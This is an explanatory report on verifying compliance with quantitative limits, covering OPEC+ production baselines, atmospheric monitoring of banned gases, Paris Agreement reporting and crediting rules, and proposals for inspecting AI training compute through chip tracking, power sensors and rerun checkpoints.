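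Iraq's minister said the country was complying because its exports were within bounds, but the limits apply to production. The government also may not know how much oil the country produces. Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* reported that the prime minister recently suspended the head of the state-owned North Oil Company during a smuggling investigation.

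A member that exceeds its target is meant to compensate by producing less later. If it pumps 100,000 barrels a day too many for 90 days, it has overproduced by 9 million barrels, which it could offset by staying 50,000 a day below its target for 180 days. Argus, one of the secondary sources, named Kazakhstan and Iraq in May 2025 as the most notable persistent overproducers. In November 2025, eight members were still promising to make up for all their overproduction since January 2024, according to Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025). The amount a member has to make up does not grow if it delays, and the group has no obvious way to enforce the cuts.

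### Measuring what a country could pump

OPEC+ members have argued about baselines for years. In 2024, the United Arab Emirates' state oil company claimed a capacity of 4.85 million barrels a day, almost a third more than OPEC's last assessment, according to Bloomberg's *OPEC+ Reopens the Fraught Debate Over Its Members’ Oil Production Capacity* (2024). Angola had left OPEC at the start of that year over its production target. The dispute continued while three consultancies reviewed members' capacity.

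In November 2025, Opec+ ministers approved a new procedure for setting production baselines from each country's maximum sustainable capacity. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines this capacity as the most crude oil a country could reach within 90 days and then average for a full year, including planned maintenance. The results would serve as baselines for 2027 and could be updated every year.

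The consultants' estimate of a country's capacity is closer to a counterfactual baseline than to a measurement. A country under a quota holds back production, so nobody can observe how much it could produce. The consultants have to judge the state of its wells, pipelines and planned projects, mostly from data that the country itself supplies and has reason to present favourably. A full test would require the country to ignore its quota for a year. The Emirates left OPEC+ in 2026 and have since raised output to record levels, which suggests that they did have spare capacity.

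The Dallas firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed most members, and others assessed Russia and Venezuela, which are under American sanctions. The original plan was to use the secondary sources' estimate of Iran's average output from August to October 2026. Those months fell during a war that disrupted oil exports from the Gulf, so they would have made a poor baseline. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026), a report in a London-based Arabic newspaper, states that Iran used its own data instead.

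On 29 November 2026, ministers accepted the results as the reference for 2027 baselines but set no new quotas. Some members asked for more talks with the consultants, and these talks are due to finish by the end of March. The Straits Times' *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said Iraq and Kazakhstan had challenged their figures as too low. Delegates said current targets would stay in place for the first quarter, and ministers plan to decide on later targets on 6 June 2027 or sooner. The day after the meeting, an Iraqi deputy prime minister said Iraq wanted a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota* (2026).

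The consultants' figure for Iraq looks more credible than Iraq's. The International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, puts Iraq's capacity at 4.87 million barrels a day, within about 1 percent of the consultants' figure, while Iraqi officials have claimed between 5.2 and 6 million. But Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* notes that OPEC+ hasn't published the country results, so outsiders can't judge the exercise as a whole. A member that dislikes its figure can also threaten to leave, as Iraq did earlier in 2026.

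For now, the limits matter less than the argument about them, because the group as a whole is expected to stay well within its combined target, much as eastern Europe did under Kyoto. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects the 17 members with quotas to produce about 32.3 million barrels a day in early 2027, against a target of 34.45 million, according to Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027*. Some members could still exceed their own limits.

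### Delays and blind spots

OPEC had an outside estimate of Iraq's October output by November. The rise in CFC-11 emissions took much longer to detect. It began in 2013, the first paper on it appeared in 2018, and a second paper identified a source region in 2019. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because scientists need several years of data to distinguish a change in the trend from a shift in the winds. The gap between reported and estimated HFC-23 emissions opened in 2015 and is still unexplained.

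Whether the method detects an emission depends on the emission's size and its distance from the monitoring station. The rise in CFC-11 was 13,000 tonnes a year with an uncertainty of 5,000, so a single plant leaking 1,000 tonnes would not have shown up in the world total. But scientists can measure South Korea's 230 tonnes of HFC-23 to within about 20 tonnes, because the emissions are close to the station at Gosan.

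Outsiders also need something they can detect from outside the site, such as a gas, a tanker's cargo or, for AI data centres, the power they draw and the buildings visible from space. A chemical sealed in a warehouse or plutonium in a container gives no such sign, so someone has to go inside to check.

More monitoring stations would help check the reported figures for gases. After the CFC-11 papers, the Montreal Protocol's members began working to extend air monitoring to more regions, and the subject was on the agenda of their 2025 meeting. But there are still no recent air-based estimates of HFC-23 for India, Russia or the United States. The locations of existing stations are also public, so somebody planning to make a banned gas could take them into account when choosing a site.

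## Baselines and reporting under the Paris Agreement, 2015–2026

Governments negotiated the Kyoto caps, but under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country chooses its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution. It must file the target and report on its progress, but the agreement does not oblige it to meet the target. Each country also chooses its own baseline. Some promise to cut emissions relative to a past year, and others relative to a business-as-usual forecast. Some set targets for something other than emissions, such as the share of renewable energy.

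### How Mexico's forecast changed its promise

In 2015, Mexico promised to emit 22 percent less greenhouse gas in 2030 than it would under business as usual. Its government forecast business-as-usual emissions of 973 million tonnes, which implied a limit of 759 million. In its December 2020 update, the government kept the 22 percent target but raised the forecast.

| Mexican target | Forecast for 2030, million tonnes | Promised cut | Implied limit, million tonnes |
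|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 973 | 22% | 759 |
| 2020 | 991 | 22% | 773 |
| 2022 | 991 | 35% | 644 |

Mexico raised its emissions forecast, which allowed it to emit another 14 million tonnes without changing its headline percentage target, although each new target under the agreement is supposed to go further than the last. Greenpeace sued, and a Mexican court suspended the update in 2021. The 2022 target was much tighter, but the limit was still 12 million tonnes higher than it would have been under the old forecast.

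A government may have good reasons to revise a forecast, such as new data on its economy, and a forecast that never changes can still be too high. If Mexico's emissions had really been heading for 850 million tonnes in 2030, the 2015 promise would have required a cut of 11 percent, about half the cut it appeared to offer. If they had been heading for 750 million, it would have required no cut. The limit is 759 million tonnes in both cases, and outsiders can't determine from the percentage alone which case is true.

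### What the two-yearly reports contain

Governments agreed the reporting rules under the UNFCCC in December 2018. Each country files a biennial transparency report, which must include a national emissions inventory and the information needed to track progress towards its target. Developed countries must also report the money, technology and training they have given to other countries.

To track progress, a government picks one or more indicators, such as total emissions, emissions per unit of economic output, or hectares of new forest. For each one, it reports a reference value and the latest value, and compares the two. After the target year, the government itself assesses whether it met the target.

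The choice of indicator can make a large difference to how a country's progress is judged. Suppose a country generates 100 units of electricity, 20 of them from renewable sources, and promises to raise the renewable share to 30 percent. Ten years later it generates 150 units, 45 of them renewable. It has met its target, but generation from non-renewable sources has grown from 80 units to 105.

The reference value can also change after a country has made its promise. If better data raise the estimate of a country's base-year emissions from 100 units to 110, a target of 20 percent below that year becomes a limit of 88 units instead of 80. Kyoto's caps, by contrast, stayed fixed in tonnes. Updating makes sense as long as the government applies the new method to every year, as the rules require. Otherwise, a better way of counting cattle could look like a rise or fall in emissions.

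Governments must also publish a forecast of future emissions under their existing policies, though developing countries that lack the capacity are only encouraged to do so. They may add a forecast that assumes those policies don't exist, which would be a counterfactual baseline, but few readers could check it. Nobody may use a forecast to judge progress unless the country has named it as its baseline. Some review teams were unsure how this rule applied to countries with business-as-usual targets. In May 2026, the experts who lead the reviews agreed that the forecast serves as the reference with which reviewers compare actual emissions, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026). If Mexico emits 750 million tonnes in 2030, it will have emitted 24 percent less than its forecast of 991 million, even if that forecast was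 implausible.

Under the inventory rules, a government enters a code instead of leaving a cell blank: "NO" if the activity doesn't occur in the country, "NE" if nobody has estimated the emissions, "IE" if they appear elsewhere in the inventory, and "C" if the figure is confidential. Montreal Protocol officials, by contrast, have had to ask governments what their blank cells meant. A government could still enter "NE" to avoid showing a figure, but it has to give a reason.

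### Easier rules for countries with weak data

Developing countries that need more time or better data can follow easier versions of many rules.

| | Standard rule | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | Three, plus any others in the target or reported before |
| Years covered | Every year from 1990 | The target's reference year, and every year from 2020 |
| Most recent year | At most two years before filing | At most three years before |
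| Uncertainty | Numerical estimates | A description, where the data are missing |
| Largest source a country may leave out | 0.05% of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower | 0.1% or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower |

The exemption in the last row lets a country that emits 200 million tonnes a year leave out sources of up to 100,000 tonnes each under the standard rule, or 200,000 under the easier one. The rules also cap the total left out this way at 0.1 or 0.2 percent of the national total, so little can go unreported. Leaving out four gases could matter more in a country with a large chemical industry.

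A government decides for itself whether it needs an easier version of a reporting rule. It must name the rule, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will have it, but reviewers may not question its decision or its timetable. The least developed countries and small island states can also choose whether and when to report.

This is more lenient towards poor countries than Kyoto's deliberately unfavourable adjustments, which applied only to developed ones. It also gives them less reason to improve their data, since a government that never does so faces no penalty. Some may improve it anyway, for their own planning or to attract climate finance.

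### What reviewers may conclude

A team of outside experts reviews each report. It checks whether the report follows the rules, considers the country's progress towards its target, and lists areas for improvement. The team issues a "recommendation" if a government has not followed a mandatory rule, and an "encouragement" if the rule is optional.

The rules forbid reviewers to judge whether a country's target is adequate, its indicators are suitable, or its policies go far enough. They can therefore ask a government to explain how it made its business-as-usual forecast, but they can't conclude that the forecast is too high, even though it is the most important number in a target measured against it.

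Conditional targets are even harder to review. Many developing countries promise a deeper cut if they receive foreign money or technology, but the lead reviewers found that they often don't describe the conditions. The lead reviewers agreed in May 2026 that each government should assess for itself whether its conditions were met. If a government reports that they were only partly met, the review team normally doesn't assess progress towards the conditional target. A government that missed such a target could therefore avoid a finding by saying that it received too little money, and the reviewers would not check that claim.

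After the expert review, other governments can question the country in writing and then at a public session. The agreement also has a compliance committee, which may open a case when a mandatory report is missing. If a report exists but has "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the rules, the committee needs the country's consent to take up the matter. The committee has no penalty like Kyoto's deduction from a country's next cap, and UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the committee's role as "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

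These limits are probably why countries as different as Saudi Arabia and Tuvalu could accept the same reporting rules. The reviews can improve an inventory and show that a government has fallen behind its own plan, but they were not designed to judge whether it promised enough.

### The first reports

The first reports were due by the end of 2024. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), an account of the compliance committee's July session, gives the position a year and a half later:

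| As of 10 July 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Had to report | 119 |
| Of these, had filed everything required | 105 |
| Least developed and small island states, which may choose | 75 |
| Of these, had filed a report | 28 |
| Expert reviews held | 84 |
| Final review reports before the committee | 43 |
| Had answered other governments' questions in the process | 49 |

Filing rates were fairly good, at 88 percent for countries with a duty to report and 37 percent for the others. Reviewing was slow. At least 133 countries had filed, but the committee had final reviews for only about a third of them. The UNFCCC scheduled another 37 countries for the question sessions in November 2026, which would leave 108 still to take part. The committee said the reviews needed sufficient funding.

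In 2025 the committee opened 208 cases, mostly because governments had not filed new targets. By July 2026, 149 of the 194 parties had filed one, and the other 45 still had an older target in force. Twelve governments with missing submissions had not answered any of the committee's letters.

These reviews do not yet show how many countries are on course. The lead reviewers' conclusions mostly concern the quality of reporting. Some governments' forecasts did not use the latest inventory data. Not all European Union members, which share a joint target, explained their national arrangements for tracking it. Review teams also differed in how they identified the help that countries needed. The lead reviewers could not agree on how to consider progress when a country has chosen its own indicators, and they postponed that question to their next meeting. The delay matters because the reports rely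 on those indicators. The compliance committee was still discussing what would count as a significant and persistent inconsistency.

In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 developing countries reported relying heavily on international consultants, especially for inventories and forecasts. Many had few trained staff, so they could lose most of what they had learned if one or two people resigned. But many also said the work had improved data collection and coordination between ministries. These improvements may turn out to be the main benefit of the first round of reporting, provided the same people stay for the second.

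### The second round and the American withdrawal

The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so many governments have to write them without a final review of their first. According to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026), nearly 40 parties, most of them developed countries, had filed inventories by 20 May, but none had filed a full report. The deadline was still more than seven months away, so the lack of full reports doesn't suggest a problem.

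Governments must also review the reporting rules by 2028. *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), by the American climate think tank C2ES, notes that some governments find certain paragraphs of the rules ambiguous or even contradictory. It recommends fixing these without reopening old political arguments. If governments can't agree on changes, the current rules stay in force.

The United States will not take part in the second round of reporting. It left the agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice, and UNFCCC's list of second reports does not include it. It had promised to cut emissions to 50–52 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, and no Paris review will now establish whether it does. Outsiders can still estimate most American emissions from fuel statistics, but they will have no official account of progress to compare with their estimates.

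As under Kyoto, the US departure does not worsen the compliance figures, because a country that has left no longer has reports due. The committee has also complained that the UNFCCC's public register still labels as "active" some targets of countries that have left the agreement or not yet joined it. It named no country, but the United States is the obvious example.

### The 2025 standard for crediting baselines

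The Paris Agreement also created a successor to the Clean Development Mechanism. The new mechanism's rules for baselines are much stricter than those for national targets, which let governments forecast their own emissions more or less as they like. A project developer must calculate the baseline using an approved method and then lower it.

UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, in force since 16 May 2025, sets out what those methods must contain. The author of a method first chooses one of three approaches:

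- Best available technology uses the emissions of the cleanest option that is affordable, environmentally sound and on sale in the area.
- An ambitious benchmark uses the average of the best performers among comparable plants or households, at most the top 20 percent.
- Existing or historical emissions uses what the site itself, or a similar group, has been emitting. The standard allows this where data on similar activities are limited.

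The second step is to calculate baseline emissions under the chosen approach, including any trend that would have changed them. For the historical approach, the standard allows a control group but doesn't require one. Such a group is much like the observed comparisons that worked best in Rau and colleagues' forest test.

The third step is the downward adjustment. Baselines from the first two approaches need none in the first year, because they should already be demanding. For historical emissions, the minimum adjustment is 10 percent of the difference between past emissions and what the project is expected to emit:

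Adjusted baseline = historical emissions − 0.1 × (historical emissions − project emissions)

For example, if a project eliminates all emissions from a factory that has been emitting 100,000 tonnes a year, the adjusted baseline is 90,000 tonnes. If the factory will still emit 40,000 tonnes, the difference is 60,000 tonnes and the baseline falls by only 6,000, to 94,000. In both cases the developer loses 10 percent of the credits.

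A larger cut applies if the historical figure is very uncertain. The developer uses the lower end of the range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. If that figure is 15 percent below the central estimate, the baseline becomes 85,000 tonnes, and the project that emits 40,000 tonnes earns 45,000 credits instead of 54,000. Developers can therefore earn more credits by measuring better, but also by claiming more certainty than the data justify.

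From the second year, the adjustment must grow annually by at least 1 percent of the first year's baseline emissions, or by an equivalent amount in steps no more than three years apart. That is 1,000 tonnes a year for the unadjusted baseline of 100,000 tonnes. The table's figures hold if the 10 percent minimum applies, project emissions stay constant and the project causes no extra emissions elsewhere.

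| | Project emits 0 | Project emits 40,000 | Project emits 85,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly credits with no adjustment | 100,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| Baseline in year 1 | 90,000 | 94,000 | 98,500 |
| Credits in year 1 | 90,000 | 54,000 | 13,500 |
| Credits in year 5 | 86,000 | 50,000 | 9,500 |
| Credits in year 10 | 81,000 | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Share of credits lost in year 10 | 19% | 25% | 70% |

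In the fourth step, the developer separately estimates business-as-usual emissions. If several futures are plausible, the developer must use the one with the lowest emissions. The estimate must include policies in force or due to start, and it must assume that people obey the law, so a factory can't earn credits for an improvement the law required. The developer then reduces this estimate as well, by the same 10 percent of the difference or by the uncertainty, whichever gives the lower result.

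Finally, the developer compares the two baselines and uses the stricter one. Suppose a new regulation would have brought the factory's emissions down to 92,000 tonnes anyway, and the project will emit 40,000. The conservative business-as-usual figure is 92,000 − 0.1 × 52,000, or 86,800 tonnes. That is below the adjusted baseline of 94,000, so the developer must adjust the baseline further downward. The developer repeats the comparison each year with actual data, and if business as usual is lower, it becomes the baseline for that year. This yearly update should largely stop projects from earning credits for emission reductions they did not cause, as long as the method updates the right figures.

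### Is the adjustment too weak or too arbitrary?

One objection is that 10 percent is far too little, because the studies of earlier credits found baselines that were wrong by several times. Suppose the factory's owner would have cut emissions to 45,000 tonnes without any credits, for commercial reasons that the developer left out. The project, which emits 40,000 tonnes, then avoids only 5,000 tonnes a year but earns 54,000 credits in the first year. The adjustment has reduced the excess from 55,000 credits to 49,000. The yearly tightening is also slow. At 1,000 tonnes a year, a baseline of 90,000 tonnes would take 90 years to reach zero, while many governments aim for net zero emissions around mid-century.

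Developers can object that the adjustment has no scientific basis. The standard does not show how either percentage was derived, and it applies the same minimum to a cement works and a village stove. If the factory would have gone on emitting 100,000 tonnes, the original baseline was right and any adjustment makes it less accurate. The 1 percent rule also removes the largest share of credits from projects that make a small improvement to a large source. The project in the last column of the table would earn nothing from its fifteenth year, even if it still avoided 15,000 tonnes annually. The standard allows exemptions from the yearly tightening, including where no credits would be left, but only for baselines from the first two approaches.

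The developers' objection is correct but limited, because the percentages work more like a tax on credits and aren't meant as estimates. When a project avoids 60,000 tonnes of emissions and sells 54,000 credits, the other 6,000 tonnes benefit the climate because no buyer can use them to offset its own emissions. Governments can reasonably require this deduction, though they could explain better why they chose 10 percent rather than 5 or 20.

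The first objection is more serious, because a modest percentage reduction cannot correct a baseline that is several times too high. Only the other steps can do that, especially the estimate of business as usual, which still depends on someone's judgment about which futures are plausible. Both percentages are minimums, so the mechanism's supervisors can require larger ones for types of project with a bad record.

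A 2026 draft of the second version of UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* keeps both percentages. Its main change is to cover programmes that combine many small projects, such as distributing cooking stoves across a country. A method could require each project to work out its own baseline scenario, or it could set one for the entire programme. A shared scenario would leave individual developers less room to pick a favourable one, but it could also bring back the adverse selection seen in the American forest credits.

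## Counting the computing power used for AI, 2020–2026

No treaty yet limits the development of AI, but researchers have spent several years working out how inspectors could check compliance with such a limit. Most proposals would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training also needs data and algorithms, but these are harder to track because people can copy them quickly and store them almost anywhere. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy for risk". They are right to say "sometimes", because two models trained with the same compute can differ a lot.

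### Estimating a training run

An outsider who knows roughly what hardware a developer used can estimate the compute with one multiplication:

Training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of time in use, or more exactly the share of the chips' top speed that goes into training. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit, can do about 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) with 16-bit numbers. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

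100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer can also calculate the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 52 trillion tokens therefore also takes about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the two estimates differ, an inspector has a reason to ask questions.

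Utilisation is usually the least certain term. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, hardware and software. The total in the example would be 2.3 × 10^26 at 30 percent utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50 percent.

If the developer left 5 percent of the chips out of its declaration, those 5,000 chips could do 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 90 days, which is more than the European Union's threshold of 10^25. To be sure that less than 10^25 FLOP was missing, inspectors would have to account for about 97 percent of the computing at this site, or 99.7 percent at a site with a million chips. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants, where a small percentage error can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

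### Thresholds in laws and proposals

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in a law later that year. A developer may exceed any of these thresholds but takes on extra duties by doing so.

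War on the Rocks describes a similar bargain between the United States and China, in which each country would declare any run above an agreed size in advance and allow monitoring. This would give each country warning of the other's large runs without preventing either from carrying them out.

Some proposals include caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for checking international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Those four, all from 2025, are by Aaron Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table below assumes 40 percent utilisation.

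| Proposal | Ban above, FLOP | Licence or monitoring above, FLOP | H100s that would reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 |

The first two proposals would ban the run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations, while the last two would allow it with a licence. Miotti and colleagues would also cap processing speed at 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20. Those are the top speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, so inspectors could check such a cap by counting chips, without knowing how they had been used.

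### Declared and undeclared uses

The research started in 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment. Researchers from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks called for computer security experts to help make claims about AI development checkable. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) turned this idea into a plan for large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough information for inspectors to reproduce parts of the run. Regulators would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

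Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, worked this out in much more detail. They consider rules on large-scale AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months, and leave smaller projects alone. Companies would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then need to establish four things:

- The company really did the work it declared.
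- That work followed the rules.
- The company's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The company has no hidden data centres.

The first two deal with declared uses, and the other two rule out undeclared ones. If all four hold, the company can't have broken the rules on a large scale. Inspectors need all four because a company that wants to cheat will look for the weakest. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a company could choose the hidden data centre and face only about a 30 percent chance of being caught.

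### Six layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. They think each layer, if fully developed, could cover all four points on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Hardware flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
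| Physical sensors | Meters help estimate total use, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Staff may be loyal to their employer |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use agents, intercepted messages and other secret sources | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

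The first layer would reveal the most about what a chip had done, but it relies on hardware that the inspected side owns and may have made. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by itself and AMD. If the chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the existing secure mode suits checks on a single chip better than checks on a full training run, because it doesn't yet work reliably across a cluster.

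Network taps avoid some of these problems because a tap is a separate, simpler device that both sides can inspect. However, a tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would record traffic for later checks, but the design is still schematic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya writes that questions about the optical hardware and manufacturing at scale also remain open.

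The three layers based on people need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 percent. With 30 people, it is 26 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since real employees influence each other, but they show why Baker and colleagues worry that fewer people would know enough to report a violation if AI took over engineering work.

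Several layers together should be much better than one. If three layers each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5 percent. They probably wouldn't be fully independent, because several of the technical methods need the same kind of secure computers to analyse secret data.

### Following chips from the factory

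To rule out hidden data centres, inspectors can start by keeping track of the chips. Each chip can have its own serial number, so the material balance works as it does for nuclear fuel assemblies, and any unexplained difference is a real discrepancy:

Chips that should be present = opening stock + deliveries − transfers − chips destroyed

Checking this balance at a known site is fairly easy. If 5,000 of 100,000 registered chips were missing, inspectors who looked for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was missing. They would need far more information to discover that all the chips were present but had been used for undeclared work 5 percent of the time.

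Newly made chips are also fairly easy to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register chips at the factory and follow them through testing and packaging to a monitored site.

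Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI matched only 15 percent of all the chips to particular facilities, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce the number of chips with no known owner to around a million.

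Most of these chips are probably in ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about, and a treaty could require their owners to declare them. For now, though, the data are too incomplete to support a strict limit. A million chips as fast as an H100 could do 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than any of the caps in the table above.

### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors could also use satellite images and electricity records to look for data centres. Large ones have distinctive cooling equipment, but smaller ones look more like other buildings.

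| H100s | Power | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Recognisable by satellite, if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.1 × 10^25 | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.1 × 10^24 | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.1 × 10^23 | No |

The dividing line at 10,000 chips comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer's software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is thin evidence. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

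The choice of cap is very important because it determines how many chips a violator would need. Breaking a ban at 10^27 operations would take about 320,000 H100s running for 90 days, and a site that large would be very difficult to hide. Breaking a ban at 10^25 would take only 3,200 for the same period, so inspectors could not rely on satellites and would need good chip records from the start. After every new chip starts going to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joins.

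### Accounting for the chips' time

At a known data centre, inspectors need to compare what the chips did with what the company declared. Suppose the company with 100,000 H100s declares a single run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Over 90 days its chips were available for 216 million chip-hours. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors calculate how many of these the declared run explains:

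Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × best achievable utilisation)

If inspectors believe that 40 percent is the best achievable utilisation, the run accounts for all 216 million. If they believe it is 50 percent, the run accounts for only 173 million, and the other 43 million look like undeclared work, though the company might just have inefficient software. Inspectors could avoid such false alarms by assuming a lower utilisation, but then they might miss a real violation. An undeclared 5 percent corresponds to the difference between a utilisation of 40 percent and one of 38 percent, and it seems doubtful that anyone could estimate another company's best utilisation so closely.

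Sensors might help detect forbidden training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the electricity use of a data centre that was supposed to run only finished models (inference). Its method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) then measured the current that a real chip drew. Software that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods of forbidden training. If those recordings were corrupt, however, it could miss training without giving any warning.

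These are good results for detecting training, but it is harder to put an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) concludes that power readings alone provide only a weak limit. With rerun samples, on-site observation and other restrictions, the amount that inspectors could not rule out fell to about 6 percent of declared capacity. If the same share applied to the 100,000-chip site, it would be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU threshold.

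### Rerunning part of a training run

Meters can't show that a company trained its model in the way it declared. Inspectors could check that by repeating some of the training. During a run, developers save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. The check would go roughly like this:

1. The company makes sealed commitments to its checkpoints, data and code.
2. The inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
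3. They load the earlier checkpoint of each pair and repeat the training up to the later one.
4. They compare their result with the company's later checkpoint.

Suppose checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments and the company's records are false for 10 percent of them. If inspectors rerun 20 segments, they have an 88 percent chance of picking at least one with false records. Those 20 segments are 2 percent of the run, and a facility with 1,000 H100s would need 180 days to repeat them. If the company saved ten times as many checkpoints, rerunning 20 segments would give about the same chance and take only 18 days. But the company would have to store all those checkpoints, each of which may take up several terabytes.

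Repeating part of the training will rarely give an identical result, because the result depends on the type of chip and on small random differences in how chips work. In some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of a false record, so inspectors could set a tolerance. A match within that tolerance shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but it doesn't fully prove that the company trained the model that way. Choi and colleagues proposed further tests in 2023, such as requiring the company to start from random values and feed in the data in a random order. Researchers have done only limited testing of these ideas, and a random order isn't possible when the model generates its own training data during training.

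Both sides also have to trust the facility where this happens. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and operate the computers so that they can trust the results, while the inspected side controls what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The same facility could check declared inference by rerunning a random sample of users' requests, but the company would have to keep those requests, which raises privacy concerns.

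### What works with existing hardware

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They thought verification could start quickly on part of the world's hardware, using security features already in leading chips. Separate network devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, though the cost and difficulty at scale were unknown. New features inside chips would take years to reach enough data centres. Baker and colleagues, however, expected skilled attackers to defeat the existing security features.

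Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for new technology, whereas most of the other methods would need years of research. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and treat the methods for known sites as sufficient, because inspectors can have chips switched off if they can't verify what the chips are doing.

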